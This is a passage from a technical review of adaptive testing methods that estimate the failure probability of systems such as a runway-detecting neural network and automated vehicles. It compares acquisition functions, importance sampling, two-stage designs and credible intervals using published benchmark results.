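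Fifteen seeds are enough to separate the top of the table from the bottom. Moran and Morato resampled the 15 runs repeatedly and recomputed the ranking each time. The portfolio and the linear schedule were mostly in the top three, expected integrated error reduction stayed in the top six, and the compromise rule was almost always in the last two places. The order within the leading group is much less certain, and the ranks of the feedback rule, REIF and expected risk varied considerably. Even a strategy that met its target in all 15 runs could have a true miss rate of up to 18%, at 95% confidence. Resampling the runs also can't show how the ranking might change with a different set of functions.

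### A function with 40 inputs

Moran and Morato ran the same strategies on a function that fails when the sum of 40 random inputs is too large. The failure probability is 0.002, and the target error was 7%, well above the sampling error.

| Strategy | Average rank | Mean number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback rule | 49.2 | 132 |
| REIF | 55.9 | 139 |
| Portfolio | 57.0 | 142 |
| Compromise rule | 64.5 | 200 |
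| Expected feasibility | 69.9 | 229 |
| Knee rule | 73.7 | 227 |
| Expected risk | 83.3 | 226 |
| U-function | 87.1 | 173 |
| Linear schedule | 95.5 | 192 |
| Expected integrated error reduction | 117.1 | 234 |
| REIF2 | 118.9 | 444 |

The linear schedule dropped from second place to ninth. For about the first 75 steps, every strategy had a relative error near 100%, which suggests that the models had not yet found the failure region. The schedule had already finished exploring by then, so a 50-test schedule may be too short for 40 inputs. It still met the target in every run, whereas the higher-ranked compromise rule never met it in some runs.

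For some strategies the error fell and then rose again, which Moran and Morato attribute to the length scales. When tests cluster near one part of the boundary, the fitting procedure shortens the length scales to match the dense local data. The model then generalises poorly to parts of the failure region with few tests, and the estimated failure probability shifts. Over-smoothing is the opposite problem, with length scales that are too long, but it also starts from tests that are too concentrated.

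The explanation is plausible but agrees only partly with the paper's results. The paper gives the feedback rule and the U-function as examples of strategies that refine too heavily, yet both settled at fairly stable errors. It names REIF and the compromise rule as strategies whose errors rose, but the compromise rule explores more than almost any other. With 10 initial tests and 40 length scales to estimate, the model fit may have been unstable under any strategy.

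### Where the benchmarks agree

Moustapha and colleagues ran a broader benchmark of 20 problems, with 2 to 100 inputs and failure probabilities from about 0.03 down to 0.0000001. They combined surrogates, sampling methods for the failure probability, criteria and stopping rules into 39 strategies, and repeated nearly every analysis 15 times. For the Gaussian process surrogates, they compared only two criteria, the U-function and expected feasibility. The U-function did better overall on accuracy and on a measure that combined accuracy with the number of tests. Expected feasibility became considerably worse with 20 or more inputs, while the U-function was hardly affected.

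This benchmark and Moran and Morato's largely agree on problems without several separate failure regions. Moran and Morato ranked expected feasibility seventh and the U-function tenth, but the U-function's low overall rank comes from the four-branch functions. It did better than expected feasibility on both of their oscillators, which have six and eight inputs.

They also scored the runs differently. When Moustapha and colleagues ranked strategies by the number of tests, they placed a run last if its error in the reliability index was above 5%. On the first four-branch function, a run that missed a quarter of the failure probability would still be within this limit, because its index would be 2.71 instead of 2.62, an error of under 4%. This ranking therefore penalises missed regions much less than Moran and Morato's does. The top-ranked strategy used expected feasibility, but no criterion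 clearly dominated the top ten.

No strategy performed best on every problem in either benchmark. Only Moran and Morato's benchmark includes schedules, feedback rules and portfolios, and three of their four rules for choosing from the front finished below REIF or just above it. The evidence for changing the balance during a run is promising but comes mainly from the people who proposed the rules.

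Both benchmarks used simulations without noise. Lyu, Binois and Ludkovski (2018), in *Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation*, studied simulators whose results vary strongly from run to run, with occasional extreme values. They tested four criteria, including look-ahead ones, on functions with one to six inputs, and measured the share of inputs that the final model misclassified. They combined each criterion with several kinds of Gaussian process to find the best pairings, because the choice of tests and the choice of model affect each other. Moustapha and colleagues found that the choice of model also matters without noise. Ordinary Gaussian processes did poorly with 20 or more inputs, but a version built around a polynomial trend still did well.

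One model Lyu and colleagues tried replaces normal noise with Student-t noise, which gives extreme results a higher probability. A result that differs greatly from nearby ones then has less influence on the fit, and $\sigma$ around it stays higher. Because $\sigma$ in this model depends on the measured outcomes, even variance sampling responds to the results. Look-ahead criteria become harder to compute because the standard deviation after the next test is no longer known in advance. Lyu and colleagues derived approximations for it.

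They also tried models that force the margin to rise or fall steadily with chosen inputs. In the braking example, such a model would assume that more detection distance is always safer. After the pass at 60 m, it would no longer predict a one-in-six chance of a crash when the car detects the obstacle at 100 m, so no criterion would choose a test there. This avoids unnecessary tests if the assumption holds, but if a radar fault causes crashes at 85 m, the model has ruled them out before the first test.

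## Finding failures, mapping the boundary and estimating failure probability

Benchmarks of acquisition functions use different measures of success. Liao and colleagues counted the separate failure regions a method found, Betti and colleagues compared the estimated boundary with the true one, and Moran and Morato measured the error in the failure probability. These measures reflect different goals, and tests that are useful for one goal can be poor choices for another.

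### One system with two failure regions

Suppose a system has two inputs, each scaled from 0 to 10, and fails in two square regions. The large region covers conditions that are rare in operation, and the small one covers common conditions. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the operational density is constant in and around each region.

| | Large region | Small region |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each side | 4 | 0.4 |
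| Share of the input space | 16% | 0.16% |
| Operational density | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| Contribution to the failure probability | 0.0016 | 0.0080 |
| Extra share of the space if the boundary is 0.1 too far out | 1.64% | 0.20% |
| Extra failure probability from the same error | 0.00016 | 0.0100 |

A tester who only wants to see the system fail should look in the large region. About one uniformly random test in six lands there, compared with one in 625 for the small region. A tester who wants to map the boundary should also spend most tests on the large region, because its boundary is ten times as long as the small region's. A map that omits the small region still classifies 99.84% of the space correctly, but the failure probability computed from that map is 0.0016, a sixth of the true value of 0.0096.

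Estimating the failure probability calls for the opposite priority. If a boundary of length $\ell$ is out by a small distance $\delta$, and the operational density along it is $p$, the estimate changes by about

$$\Delta P_f \approx p\,\ell\,\delta.$$

Each unit of boundary around the small region therefore matters 500 times as much as one around the large region. Placing the large region's boundary 0.1 too far out raises the estimated failure probability by 1.7%, while the same error around the small region more than doubles it.

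This priority changes with the operational distribution. If the system moves to a place where the rare conditions are ten times as common, the large region contributes 0.016 and becomes the main risk. An accurate map of both boundaries would still be valid there and need only new weights.

Moss and colleagues divide safety validation into three tasks: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the failure probability. They argue that estimating the probability achieves the other two tasks, because it requires knowing how all the failures are distributed. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) also calls probability estimation the more comprehensive assessment. The argument doesn't extend to mapping the boundary. In the example, an estimate can be within 2% of the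 true probability while the large region's boundary is wrong along its entire length.

Moss and colleagues use a separate measure for each task. For falsification it is the share of tests that fail, and for the most likely failure it is the highest operational density among the failures found. For probability estimation it is the relative error. They also report the share of the space that the model classifies correctly, and how well the tests cover the space. For coverage, they take a grid with spacing $\delta$ and measure the distance $d_j$ from each of its $n$ points to the nearest test:

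$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\min(d_j,\delta)}{\delta}.$$

Repeatedly testing one failure-prone region can produce a high share of failures. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) therefore sets the stricter goal of finding many failures across diverse conditions within a fixed budget. Its acquisition function rewards both predicted danger and coverage.

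### Bayesian safety validation

Moss and colleagues designed Bayesian safety validation for systems that report only pass or fail. The method runs three tests per round and chooses each with a different criterion.

The surrogate is a Gaussian process fitted to log-odds. A failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, but the log-odds of 1 and 0 are infinite, so the method first moves the two values inward to $1-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a failure becomes $\log(0.99/0.01) = 4.6$ and a pass becomes −4.6. The Gaussian process predicts a value $\hat z(x)$ on this scale, and the logistic function turns it back into a chance of failure:

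$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\hat z(x)}}.$$

(The full version has a constant for the steepness of the curve and a small correction that undoes the inward shift.) The predicted boundary is where $\hat f(x) = 0.5$. Since the Gaussian process has a mean of zero, $\hat f$ is also close to 0.5 far from every test. Untested stretches therefore count as undecided, whereas the model in the braking example predicted a comfortable margin there.

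Let $\hat\sigma(x)$ be the standard deviation, $p(x)$ the operational density and $t$ the number of the round. The three criteria are:

1. Exploration picks the input with the largest $\hat\sigma(x)\,p(x)^{1/(\alpha t)}$.
2. Boundary refinement picks the input with the largest $\big[\hat f(x)(1-\hat f(x)) + \lambda\hat\sigma(x)\big]\,p(x)^{1/(\alpha t)}$, with $\lambda = 0.1$. The product $\hat f(1-\hat f)$ peaks at 0.25 on the predicted boundary.
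3. Failure-region sampling considers only inputs where $\hat f(x) + \lambda\hat\sigma(x) \ge 0.5$ and draws one at random, with probability proportional to $p(x)$.

The exponent $1/(\alpha t)$ makes the operational weighting fade over successive rounds. In the two-region example, the density around the small region is 500 times that around the large one. With $\alpha = 1$, the weighting favors the small region by 500 to 1 in the first round, 1.9 to 1 in the tenth and 1.06 to 1 in the hundredth. Exploration and refinement begin with common conditions and later spread to rare ones, while failure-region sampling keeps the full weighting in every round.

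### What each criterion contributed

Moss and colleagues tested every combination of criteria to see what each criterion adds, using a problem with two square failure regions, one in less common conditions than the other. Each combination had 90 tests, split equally among its criteria, and 5 random seeds.

| Criteria | Share of tests that failed | Relative error in failure probability | Coverage | Space classified correctly |
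|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.233 | 0.980 |
| Boundary refinement | 0.411 | 0.937 | 0.056 | 0.960 |
| Failure sampling | 0.707 | 0.217 | 0.066 | 0.960 |
| Exploration and refinement | 0.189 | 0.185 | 0.159 | 0.980 |
| Refinement and failure sampling | 0.436 | 0.248 | 0.087 | 0.965 |
| Exploration and failure sampling | 0.318 | 0.101 | 0.163 | 0.976 |
| All three | 0.298 | 0.036 | 0.138 | 0.978 |

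Failure sampling found the most failures, and exploration covered the space best. With boundary refinement alone, the estimated failure probability was off by 94%, which Moss and colleagues attribute to the search concentrating on a single failure region. That concentration is a little surprising, because the boundary refinement score is also high in untested regions, where $\hat f$ is near one half. The operational weighting may have kept the search in common conditions for too long.

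Using all three criteria together gave the smallest error, which was the main measure, and also found the most likely failure. Exploration alone came close, with an error of 4.4% against 3.6%. Because Moss and colleagues kept the kernel's settings fixed, exploration alone chose each test without using the results of earlier ones.

Exploration with refinement classified the space most accurately, scoring 0.9801 against 0.9795 for exploration alone. The range of useful scores is narrow because failures fill only about 5% of this space, so a model that predicted no failures would score about 0.95. However, when refinement was added to exploration, the estimate of the failure probability had a much larger error than with exploration alone. Either refinement drew tests away from where they were most useful, or the differences are partly due to chance.

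Five seeds are too few to show which method is better. If two methods were equally good, one would still beat the other on all five seeds one time in 16, so even that result would be weak evidence of a difference. Moss and colleagues report no spread for these figures.

The comparison with other designs is more convincing. With 999 tests and 3 seeds on the same problem, the full method's relative error was 0.007. Four designs that don't use earlier results to choose tests, including a Latin hypercube and a regular grid, had errors of 0.17 to 0.27 even though they classified about 99% of the space correctly. On a problem with failures far out in the tail of the operational distribution, the Latin hypercube classified 99.2% of the space correctly, but its estimate of the failure probability was off by 45%. On a third problem, the grid's error was only 0.003, compared with 0.001 for the full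 method.

Exploration on its own did better with 90 tests than these four designs did with 999. This is probably because exploration uses the operational weighting and the other designs don't, but with so few seeds it could also be chance.

### The runway detector

Moss and colleagues then applied the method to the neural network that detects runways, using images from a flight simulator. The glide slope angle was normally distributed around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the distance ranged from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles, with short distances more likely. A test counted as a failure if the network missed the runway.

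The network failed 571 of 999 tests, with failures in several separate regions. The estimated failure probability was 0.0058, and it settled after just over 400 tests. The same number of random draws from the operational distribution as the full 999 tests would have produced about 6 failures. The company developing the aircraft was using the method to supplement its certification work with the US aviation regulator.

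Nobody knows the detector's true failure probability, so the error of the estimate is also unknown. Moss and colleagues stress that the estimate depends heavily on the assumed distributions of angles and distances, which they did not learn from flight data.

### Why the failure rate among chosen tests isn't the risk

The detector failed 57% of the chosen tests, about a hundred times the estimated failure probability. The 57% depends on which tests the method chose, and a method better at finding failures would have produced a higher figure for the same detector. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that failure probabilities can mislead when testers speed up the search for failures.

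Importance sampling corrects for this if the tests are random draws from a known density $q(x)$, called the proposal. Each observed failure counts with the weight $p(x)/q(x)$, the ratio between how often the input occurs in use and how often the tester draws it:

$$\hat P_f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{g(x_i)\le 0\}.$$

In the two-region example, suppose 50 tests are spread over the large region and 50 over the small one. Every test fails, so the raw failure rate is 100%. The proposal's density is 0.5/16 = 0.03125 in the large region and 0.5/0.16 = 3.125 in the small one. The weights are therefore 0.0001/0.03125 = 0.0032 and 0.05/3.125 = 0.016. Their average is 0.0096, which is the true failure probability.

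But the formula works only if the proposal can produce every kind of failure. Suppose the tester doesn't know about the small region and draws all 100 tests from the large one. Each test fails and has a weight of 0.0001/0.0625 = 0.0016, so the estimate is 0.0016. Because the weights are all equal, the estimated standard error is zero, even though the estimate misses five sixths of the failure probability.

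The formula also needs the density from which each test was drawn, and a test has none if it was chosen as a criterion's single best candidate. For systems with random outcomes, Moss and colleagues therefore draw tests at random, with higher scores more likely, and record the density of each draw. They tried this on a simulated agent that has to find its position from noisy observations. In a version where failures were rare, about 9% of the chosen tests failed, although the failure probability estimated from 100,000 ordinary runs was about 0.00041. The weighted estimate was stable and varied less than the estimate from ordinary sampling with the same number of tests.

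For the runway detector, they computed the surrogate's pass/fail prediction at 250,000 grid points and averaged these predictions, weighted by operational density, instead of reweighting the test results. The weighting corrects for the grid's even spacing, but the surrogate's wrong predictions still affect the estimate.

### When to stop mapping and start estimating

A common compromise is to use the surrogate to find failures and new tests to estimate their probability. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a workflow that finds the likely failure region, aims tests at it and then certifies the failure probability statistically. Cole and colleagues' importance sampling followed the same plan. A tester on a fixed budget has to divide the tests between finding failures and estimating their probability.

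Booth and Renganathan noticed that learning more about the failure boundary soon stops improving the estimate of failure probability. On a two-input function with a budget of 150 tests, the estimate had levelled off by about test 100, so the last 50 tests near the boundary barely changed it. Their two-stage design detects this point and uses the remaining tests differently.

The method first draws a large sample of $M$ inputs from the operational distribution and keeps it throughout. After every 10 tests, it estimates the failure probability, $\hat P_f$, as the fraction of these inputs that the surrogate predicts will fail. The first stage ends once two successive changes in the estimate are smaller than its standard error, $\sqrt{\hat P_f(1-\hat P_f)/M}$. The rule also requires at least 10 observed failures, because an estimate of zero can look stable from the beginning.

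In the second stage, they take the inputs in the sample with the highest verdict entropy and run real tests there until the budget is gone. The final estimate uses real results where they exist and predictions elsewhere:

$$\hat P_f = \frac{1}{M}\left[\sum_{x_i\ \text{tested}}\mathbf{1}\{g(x_i)\le 0\} + \sum_{x_i\ \text{untested}}\mathbf{1}\{\mu(x_i)\le 0\}\right].$$

In the braking example, the model wrongly predicts collisions between 45 m and 47 m. Second-stage tests would fall around that range and correct the predictions there. Refitting the surrogate would then correct the predictions at neighbouring points too.

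Booth and Renganathan compared this design with spending the whole budget on the boundary and with two versions of importance sampling that used a proposal fitted to predicted failures. They ran each method 30 times on four functions.

| Function | Inputs | True failure probability | First batch | Total tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbie | 2 | 0.000075 | 20 | 150 |
| Ishigami | 3 | 0.00019 | 50 | 300 |
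| Plateau | 4 | 0.00043 | 30 | 200 |
| Hartmann-6 | 6 | 0.000010 | 100 | 600 |

Every run finished its first stage with tests left over, although the stopping point varied a lot between runs. The two-stage design was more accurate on three functions than using every test on the boundary, and about as accurate on Herbie. Importance sampling was right on average, but its estimates varied the most on all four functions. That fits the earlier results of Cole and colleagues, who got well-centred estimates but used 1,000 tests for each.

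Booth and Renganathan also object to importance sampling on principle. Two testers could draw the same inputs from different proposal distributions and see identical results, but report different failure probabilities because their weights would differ.

The second-stage tests come from the operational distribution, but the first-stage tests can come from anywhere in the input space. Booth and Renganathan tried restricting all the tests to operational samples and couldn't get reasonable results. Nearly all of the first tests landed in common, safe conditions, the surrogate was poor, and later tests did not fix it. This suggests that the strong early weighting in Bayesian safety validation could backfire when every failure lies in rare conditions.

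Their application was a simulation of air flowing round a wing section, with seven inputs and about 30 minutes per run. A run failed if the ratio of lift to drag was below 3. They carried out the whole procedure twice, with 500 runs each time. The first stage ended after 180 and 160 runs respectively. The two estimates of the failure probability, 0.000337 and 0.000343, differ by 2%, which is well within the sampling error. Each procedure took about ten days of simulation, whereas plain Monte Carlo would need about 17 years for 10% accuracy. The agreement is reassuring, but both attempts could have missed the same failure region.

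The design depends on a simulator that always returns the same result for the same input. If results vary, one run is not enough to establish whether an input causes a failure.

### Using every test for both jobs

Renganathan and Booth changed their view a year later. In *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026), they argue that the proposal matters most and that every test should improve both the proposal and the surrogate.

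The ideal proposal is the operational distribution restricted to the failure region, $q^*(x) = p(x)/P_f$ for inputs that fail and zero elsewhere. Every draw from it fails and has the weight $p(x)/q^*(x) = P_f$, so a single test would give $P_f$ exactly. In the two-region example, this proposal would put one sixth of the tests in the large region and five sixths in the small one. However, constructing it requires knowing the failure region and $P_f$ in advance.

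Their method approaches it step by step:

1. Draw ten million inputs from the operational distribution and compute the surrogate's chance of failure $\pi(x)$ at each.
2. Weight each input by $\pi(x)^{0.97}$ and smooth the weighted inputs into a density $\hat q$. An exponent below 1 trusts the surrogate slightly less.
3. Draw five tests from the mixture $(1-\eta)\,\hat q + \eta\,p$, run them and refit the surrogate.
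4. Reduce $\eta$, which starts at 0.3, and repeat from step 2.

This method chooses tests by random draw rather than by maximising an acquisition function. The share $\eta$ taken from the operational distribution keeps some tests outside the predicted failure region. Renganathan and Booth prove that, under their assumptions, the proposal distribution converges to the ideal one and the tests eventually reach every part of the space.

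"Eventually" can be a long time. For example, if $\eta$ falls with the square root of the number of rounds, only about 28 of the first 500 tests come from the exploration part. Those 28 tests have about a 3% chance of hitting a failure region with an operational probability of 0.001.

The final estimate has two parts. One is the failure probability according to the surrogate, computed from a very large weighted sample. The other is a correction from the real tests,

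$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{g(x_i)\le 0\} - \mathbf{1}\{\mu(x_i)\le 0\}\Big]\frac{p(x_i)}{\bar q(x_i)},$$

where $\bar q$ is the average of all the proposals used so far. In principle the correction removes the surrogate's bias. However, the surrogate was fitted to these same tests, and a noise-free Gaussian process reproduces the result at every tested input. The two indicators are then always equal and the correction is zero. To detect the surrogate's mistakes, it would need tests that the surrogate has not seen.

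Renganathan and Booth repeated each experiment 10 times. The table shows roughly how many tests the estimate needed to settle near the true value.

| Problem | Inputs | Failure probability | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbie, lower threshold | 2 | 0.0020 | 100 |
| Herbie, higher threshold | 2 | 0.000091 | 200 |
| Four-branch, two thresholds | 2 | 0.023 and 0.00071 | a few hundred |
| Cantilever beam | 4 | 0.00035 | 75 |
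| Shaft under bending and torsion | 5 | 0.0000047 | under 100 |

The figures for the beam and the shaft include 50 initial tests spread at random, so the method needed only a few rounds. On Herbie, ordinary importance sampling with the same tests consistently underestimated the failure probability. An older adaptive method overestimated it, and designs that split the budget between a surrogate and importance sampling were inaccurate whatever the split.

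These results conflict with the two-stage design less than the argument does. The version that relied on weighted test results did poorly, and if the correction is zero, the successful estimate comes entirely from the surrogate. In that case, both studies suggest that with a few hundred tests, a surrogate trained on well-placed tests gives a better estimate than importance sampling alone. Renganathan and Booth did not compare their method with their own two-stage design, so it is still unclear which of the two places the tests better.

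### Credible intervals for the failure probability

All these methods report a single number, but a regulator would also want to know how far off it could be. *Gaussian Process Regression for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) explains that, under a Gaussian process, each curve that fits the results has its own failure probability, so the failure probability is a random variable with a mean and a variance.

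Sorokin and Rao (2023), in *Credible Intervals for Probability of Failure with Gaussian Processes*, turn this into an interval with a short argument. Let $\hat P_f$ be the share of operational inputs that the model predicts will fail. Its error can't exceed the share of inputs with a wrong verdict. Under the model, the expected value of that share is $L$, the average of $\Phi(-U(x))$ over the operational distribution, which is also the loss that stepwise uncertainty reduction minimises. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds $1/a$ times its mean with probability at most $a$. So with probability at least $1-a$ under the model, the true failure probability lies in

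$$\hat P_f \pm \frac{L}{a}.$$

A 95% interval has a half-width of $20L$. After two tests in the braking example, $L$ is about 0.13, so the interval covers every possible probability from 0 to 1. To estimate a failure probability of 0.001 to within 10%, $L$ has to fall to 0.000005, or 5 expected wrong verdicts per million inputs. The stopping rule in Yeh's experiments allowed expected errors of 2% of the predicted failures, which corresponds to an interval of plus or minus 40% of the estimate.

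The formula works with any acquisition function. Sorokin and Rao drew batches of tests at random, with probability proportional to each input's chance of a wrong verdict, so that a team could run many simulations in parallel. They tried the method on five functions with one to six inputs, and the interval always contained the true failure probability. They also applied it to a tsunami simulation, counting a wave above 3 m as a failure.

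The true error was usually at least ten times smaller than the interval suggested. The interval is this wide because Markov's inequality covers the worst case and the argument ignores that wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel. A team that waits for a narrow interval may therefore run many more tests than it needs. There is also little evidence on rare failures, since the true failure probability was between 0.16 and 0.50 on four of the functions and 0.0074 on the fifth.

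The interval can also be far too narrow, because the 95% is a probability under the Gaussian process. Sorokin and Rao caution that their results depend heavily on the kernel and its settings. If a model of the two-region system locates the large region exactly and predicts safety everywhere else with near certainty, $L$ is close to zero, and the interval is so narrow around 0.0016 that it excludes the true value of 0.0096.

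The guarantee for the conformal intervals of Jaber and colleagues holds even if the Gaussian process is wrong. But even when the tests are interchangeable, it applies to one new input at a time. With a 90% target, the cautious version allows up to 10% of inputs, on average, to have margins outside their intervals, and the less cautious version allows up to 20%. Only 0.22% of inputs fail on the four-branch system, so the margins of all the failing inputs could lie outside their intervals without violating the guarantee.

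## Adaptive testing of automated vehicles and robots

Two numbers, an angle and a distance, describe each test of the runway detector. A driving policy, by contrast, responds to other vehicles, pedestrians and road layout, which all change from moment to moment, so testers first have to reduce each scenario to a short list of numbers. They can study one manoeuvre and vary a few quantities, such as speed and the gap between vehicles, or train a neural network to turn recorded traffic into a list of numbers, called an embedding. With either method, scenarios that differ in important ways can have the same numbers, so the same test input can give different results.

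Simulators add variation of their own. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (*Beyond Infraction Scores*, 2026) ran one scenario five times in the CARLA driving simulator with the same traffic seed and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics engine's results diverged.

Developers can usually run a scenario in several ways, from a quick simulation to a run on a test track. Multi-fidelity testing combines these methods, so the acquisition function must choose the method as well as the input.

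### Benefit per unit of cost

*An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis* (Gong, Feng and Pan, 2022) studies cut-ins, in which another vehicle changes lanes just in front of the tested car. The two inputs are the gap between the vehicles at that moment and how fast it is changing. Their operational distribution comes from 414,770 recorded cut-ins. The outcome is the smallest gap over the next 10 seconds, and a gap below a threshold counts as an accident.

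Let $\pi(x)$ be the Gaussian process's chance of an accident at $x$. The verdict there has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\pi(x)(1-\pi(x))}$. Averaging this over the operational distribution gives

$$U = \int \sqrt{\pi(x)\,(1-\pi(x))}\;p(x)\,dx.$$

The model's standard deviation for the accident rate is at most $U$, the value it would have if the errors at all inputs were perfectly correlated. The benefit $B(x)$ of a test at $x$ is the expected reduction in $U$.

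Gong and colleagues avoid averaging over possible results by assuming that the test will return exactly the predicted margin, so $\mu$ stays the same everywhere and only $\sigma$ shrinks. In the braking example, this shortcut gives a 19% chance of a wrong verdict at 45 m after a test at 50 m, whereas averaging gives 10%. The shortcut therefore understates the benefit of the test, but this does no harm as long as the ranking of candidates stays roughly right. Gong and colleagues present the criterion as new to reliability analysis, but apart from the shortcut it is very close to the tighter bound that Bect and colleagues derived for stepwise uncertainty reduction in 2010.

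With two simulators, they write the expensive one as the cheap one plus a difference,

$$f_h(x) = f_l(x) + d(x),$$

and model $f_l$ and $d$ as separate Gaussian processes. A cheap run gives information about $f_l$ but none about $d$, so it is worth little where the two simulators may disagree strongly. The rule picks the simulator $i$ and input $x$ with the largest $B_i(x)/c_i$, where $c_i$ is the cost of a run. If an expensive run would reduce $U$ by 0.010 and a run at a fifth of the cost would reduce it by 0.004, the cheap run wins, with 0.020 per unit of cost against 0.010.

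The experiment used a standard equation for how drivers follow the vehicle ahead in place of the car. The slow simulator solved it in steps of 0.2 s, and the faster ones used longer steps. The last column shows the total computation, measured in runs of the slow simulator, needed until the middle 70% of repeated estimates lay within 10% of the true accident rate of 0.0015.

| Time step of the cheap simulator | Cost of a cheap run | Error in the accident rate if used alone | Cheap runs chosen per expensive run | Total cost |
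|---|---|---|---|---|
| None available | – | – | – | 82 |
| 0.5 s | 0.4 | −8% | 6.6 | 42 |
| 1 s | 0.2 | −19% | 6.2 | 38 |
| 2 s | 0.1 | −25% | 8.2 | 39 |
| 5 s | 0.04 | +217% | 4.1 | over 60 |

Random testing would need about 72,000 slow runs to meet the same standard, so most of the reduction comes from the surrogate and the choice of inputs. Adding a fast simulator then halves the number of slow runs still needed, even if it is wrong by 25%. But the simulator with 5-second steps predicted accidents in a region where there are none, and 200 of its runs in the first batch skewed the model. The rule chose fewer fast runs in that case, but the estimates converged no faster than with the slow simulator alone.

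### Finding failures and estimating their rate together

*Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, by Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues at the self-driving company Waymo, tried a similar approach on 44,911 segments of recorded traffic. One network compressed each segment to 512 numbers, and a second reduced these to 12 so that a Gaussian process could handle them. Each segment came with 32 simulated continuations. The team took the shortest time to collision in each and used the 25th percentile of the 32 values as the segment's outcome. They set the threshold so that 1% of segments, about 450, counted as failures.

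The reduced version of a test ran only 5 of the 32 continuations, so it measured the same thing as the full version but with more noise. The criterion minimises the expected average of $\pi(1-\pi)$ after the next batch, per continuation run, which is again stepwise uncertainty reduction. It favours segments that have an uncertain verdict and resemble many others.

The first stage used as much computation as 50 full simulations, including 20 chosen at random. The team then drew about 2,250 more segments for full simulation, selecting the most likely failures most often, and used importance sampling to estimate the failure rate. The table shows how the choice of first-stage tests affected the second stage.

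| First-stage tests | Share of all failures found | Relative variance of the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random, expensive only | 0.37 | 0.057 |
| Adaptive, expensive only | 0.39 | 0.010 |
| Random, both versions | 0.46 | 0.014 |
| Adaptive, both versions | 0.51 | 0.009 |

For finding failures, the less resource-intensive version helped much more than adaptive selection did. For estimating the rate, adaptive selection alone helped slightly more than that version alone.

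Sinha and colleagues also report a variance 15 times smaller than that of Monte Carlo sampling. But their Monte Carlo baseline gave segments random scores and had a relative variance of 0.135. Plain uniform sampling of 2,250 segments would have a relative variance of about 0.044, so a fivefold reduction is a fairer figure.

### Testing inside a region or along its edge

A team that wants examples of one kind of behaviour may prefer tests well inside the region where it occurs to tests on the region's boundary. Nikova, Rojas Gonzalez and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated emergency brake in *Trade-Offs in Bayesian Active Learning for Feasible Region Identification*. A car drives along a street at 5 to 15 m/s while another, hidden behind a parked vehicle, reverses out at up to 5 m/s. They wanted to identify the safe region, which covers 43.8% of the input space in two separate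 pieces.

The criterion that favours the inside of the region multiplies the model's predicted probability of a safe result by $\sigma^2$. Two compromise rules choose from the Pareto front of these two quantities, with weights that change from test to test. Each method chose 100 tests after 20 evenly spread ones, and the team repeated this ten times.

On average, 68 of the 100 chosen tests were safe with the criterion that favours the inside of the safe region, 54 with the compromise rules, and 34 to 41 with four boundary-focused criteria. The boundary-focused criteria therefore produced 59 to 66 failures, not many more than the 56 expected from random tests. A tester looking for failures could reverse the sign of the target, which would make the first criterion favour failures instead.

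None of the criteria had clearly converged on an accurate map after 100 tests. The measured severity jumps at the boundary, and near a reversing speed of zero, a tiny increase in speed turns a safe run into a serious collision. Nikova and colleagues modelled severity directly with a Gaussian process, which handles such jumps poorly, as it does in the simulators of Betti and colleagues.

### Using one system to predict failures in another

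The methods of Gong and Waymo need a cheap simulator that resembles the expensive one. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, from August 2026, deals with pairs that may match poorly, such as a robot and its simulation. The method treats the cheap system, the proxy, as a biased source of hints about the target system. Each round has four steps:

1. Group the scenarios tested so far into clusters, and shortlist the candidates with the highest coverage score.
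2. Estimate how badly the target system would do in each, using the proxy.
3. Keep the candidates whose estimate exceeds the failure threshold, and divide them into as many groups as there are tests in the batch.
4. Test the candidate nearest the centre of each group, then retrain the surrogate, which is a neural network.

The second step uses a control variate, a standard way to reduce the noise in an average. Take $n$ scenarios similar to the candidate, with predicted target scores $\hat y_i$ and proxy scores $s_i$, and run the proxy on $k$ more. The estimate is

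$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat y_i - \beta s_i) + \frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_j.$$

If the first $n$ scenarios happen to be easier for the proxy than the other $k$, the formula raises the estimate. The best $\beta$ multiplies the variance by $1 - \frac{k}{n+k}\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores. Even with unlimited proxy runs, a correlation of 0.5 removes only a quarter of the variance, and one of 0.15 removes 2%. The target scores in the formula are predictions from the surrogate, so the proxy cannot correct bias in the surrogate.

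The coverage score in the first step is a mutual information, like BALD. It measures how much knowing a scenario's cluster, which may be a new one, reduces uncertainty about whether the scenario extends the tested range. The score is meant to favour scenarios between clusters or far from all of them, but the formulas favour distant scenarios only up to a point. With a single cluster, a scenario one and a half cluster widths from its centre can score up to 0.80 bits, but one three widths away can score at most 0.09. At that distance the scenario almost certainly belongs to a new cluster under the model, so knowing its cluster adds little information.

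The researchers tried the method on four tasks:

| Task | Proxy | Target | Numbers per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion planning for a car (nuPlan) | replay of recorded traffic | simulation that reacts to the car | 384 |
| Robot arm picking up a can (SIMPLER) | simulator | simulator with different visuals | 19 |
| Four-legged robot following speed commands | simulator | real robot | 3 |
| Perception in driving images (KITTI) | synthetic copies | real images | not given |

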